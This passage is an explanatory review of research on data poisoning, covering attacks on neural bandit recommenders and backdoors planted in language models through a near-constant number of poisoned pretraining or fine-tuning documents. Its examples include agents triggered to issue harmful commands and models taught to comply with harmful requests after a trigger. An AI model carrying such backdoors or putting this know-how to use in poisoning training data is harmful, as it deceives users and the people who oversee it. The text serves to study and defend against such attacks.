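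However, a positive margin means that the attack fails against a learner that predicts rewards accurately, which is the opposite of what this condition needs. The margin is the best option's lead over the target, minus twice the largest change in reward that an altered context can cause. Suppose the lead is 0.5 and an altered context can shift an option's reward by at most 0.1. The margin is then 0.3, so the paper would treat the target as attackable. But if the attacker raises the target's reward by 0.1 and lowers the best option's by 0.1, the best option still leads by 0.3, and an accurate learner would keep choosing it.

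In tests on Yelp restaurant ratings, the attack achieved its aim in 78.8% of attempts against NeuralUCB, a neural version of UCB, and in 66.0% against a neural version of Thompson sampling. It succeeded in 53.4% of attempts against R-NeuralUCB, which gives less weight to suspicious data.

R-NeuralUCB's regret under the standard attack averaged 673 over three datasets. Each round adds at most 1 to regret, so the 200 attacked rounds account for at most 200 of this. The rest comes from rounds without an attack, where the learner loses reward through ordinary exploration and perhaps lasting effects of the attack. The total alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

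Telikani and Gandomi also varied the budget from 60 to 350 attacks. They varied the number of rounds from 1,000 to 8,000 only to measure computing time, and kept the budget fixed when they did. The results therefore show what a given number of attacks achieves in a run of 5,000 rounds, but not how the number of attacks needed grows with the number of rounds.

### A near-constant number of documents

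In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict text from very large collections, much of it from the public web. The length of pretraining is usually measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied this length in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

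The documents were meant to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 as success, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

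The next table compares 250 poisoned documents with a budget of 0.1% of the training data, the share that earlier work assumed. It uses the average document length of 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
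| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

In these runs, larger models were also trained for longer. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean data. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. The attack worked about equally well, so at a fixed model size, the amount of clean data made little difference over a fourfold range.

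Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, allowed the researchers to test a wider range of dataset sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

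success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, this gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows like log log n, so it is nearly constant but not exactly so. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same range. The one they give for GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts only 32 to 37 examples for 80% success, well below the observed 50 to 90, perhaps because they rounded its coefficients.

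The Llama result is also narrower than the size of its datasets suggests, because the evidence for refusing harmful requests didn't grow with the dataset. Each dataset contained exactly as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and the rest of the data was harmless instructions. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, by contrast, every clean example was an English answer, so the evidence for answering in English grew a hundredfold.

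The number of poisoned examples needed also varies with training settings and between models. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, by a factor of 16. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies backdoors in small sets of added weights, a reliable backdoor took about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 in one with 7 billion. Because this comparison is between model sizes, it doesn't measure how the number grows with training time.

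### A harder behaviour

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues tested for it before the model had any further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models, fine-tuned them on clean data into agents that carry out tasks with computer commands, and checked whether a trigger still made the agents issue a harmful one.

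In the main experiment, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, were poisoned. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. When the trigger was a type of file path that could appear in an ordinary request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. In single attempts with this trigger, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 10.5% of prompts.

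These runs vary model size at a fixed length and share. A smaller set of runs is more relevant to scaling, because the training data grew with the model while the number of poisoned documents stayed the same. The table shows success over 32 attempts after all the clean training. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
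|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| File path | 250 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| File path | 2,500 | 0% | 0% | – |

So 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour. The table can't show whether the number needed for this behaviour is also constant. With 50,000 documents, success rises from 0.6% to 20.8% and then falls to 0.8%, but each figure comes from a single run, and results can vary widely by chance. In the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

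The two papers also use poisoned documents of different lengths. The figures from Hu and colleagues imply about 200 tokens per document, so 250 of theirs contain about an eighth as much text as 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Their runs with 2,500 documents are closer in volume, but the success rate was still at most 1.4%. The form of the documents matters too. With another design at the same 0.1% share, the file-path trigger's success rate on the largest model was 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

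Clean training after pretraining may explain part of the difference. Souly and colleagues separately taught models to switch to German after a trigger, then trained them to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. With Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same kind of training cut it almost to zero. Hu and colleagues never trained their agents against the backdoor, and it survived at the 0.1% share.

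### Poisoned preference labels

Souly and colleagues also discuss two studies of backdoors in the human preference data used to fine-tune language models. Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the comparisons used to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers. Fu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both studies found such attacks feasible, but according to Souly and colleagues, neither examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Their results therefore don't show whether an attacker needs a constant number of poisoned labels or a constant share of the data.

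The theoretical results on preference data described earlier suggest that an attacker must poison a constant share of the data. However, those results concern changing what a model prefers in general, while a backdoor changes its behaviour only when a trigger is present.

### Why a hidden trigger may be cheaper

The number may stay nearly constant because clean data contain almost no evidence about the trigger. To overturn a preference in stored data, an attacker must outweigh the genuine records that support it, but if a trigger never appears in the clean data, there are no such records to outweigh.

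Suppose the treatment learner keeps separate averages for patients with and without a rare code in their files. For treatment A, it has 50,000 clean records from patients without the code and 5 from patients with it, and the average reward in both groups is 0.7. To lower an average to 0.4 with fake rewards of 0, an attacker needs three quarters as many fake records as genuine ones, which means 37,500 for patients without the code but only 4 for patients with it. If the log grows a hundredfold and the code still appears only 5 times, the attacker needs 3.75 million fake records to change the treatment of patients without the code, but still only 4 for those with it.

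A neural network has to learn that the trigger is an exception to everything it has learned about similar prompts, because it doesn't keep separate averages. This could explain why it needs dozens or hundreds of poisoned examples instead of a handful. Souly and colleagues' attacks on Pythia required more poisoned examples when many appeared in the same batch, which led them to suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

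The explanation fits the GPT-3.5 experiment, where a hundredfold increase in English answers barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The higher learning efficiency of larger models can't account for that result, because the model stayed the same. Damage that doesn't depend on a trigger also behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly

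C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. If C and a stayed fixed and a were 1, adding the same number of corrupted documents to a hundred times as much data would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues compared models at several points in training, but they varied the poisoned share and did not test for backdoors, so the contrast is only indirect support.

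When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later training on harmless instructions eventually removed the backdoor, even though those instructions contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests. Poisoned examples spread throughout training may therefore work partly because they keep reinforcing the backdoor.

The results for agents also fit poorly with the simplest version of the explanation. The file path worked far better as a trigger than the rare string, which should be easier to install because clean text hardly ever contains it. But the comparison isn't fair, because the prompts with file paths were requests for help setting up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural step, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks.

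The explanation therefore remains a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by adding clean documents in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows, and increasing their number in proportion to the training data. If the attack needs few poisoned documents because the clean data lacks such counterexamples, the number needed should then grow with the data. If it stays near 250, something else must explain the result.
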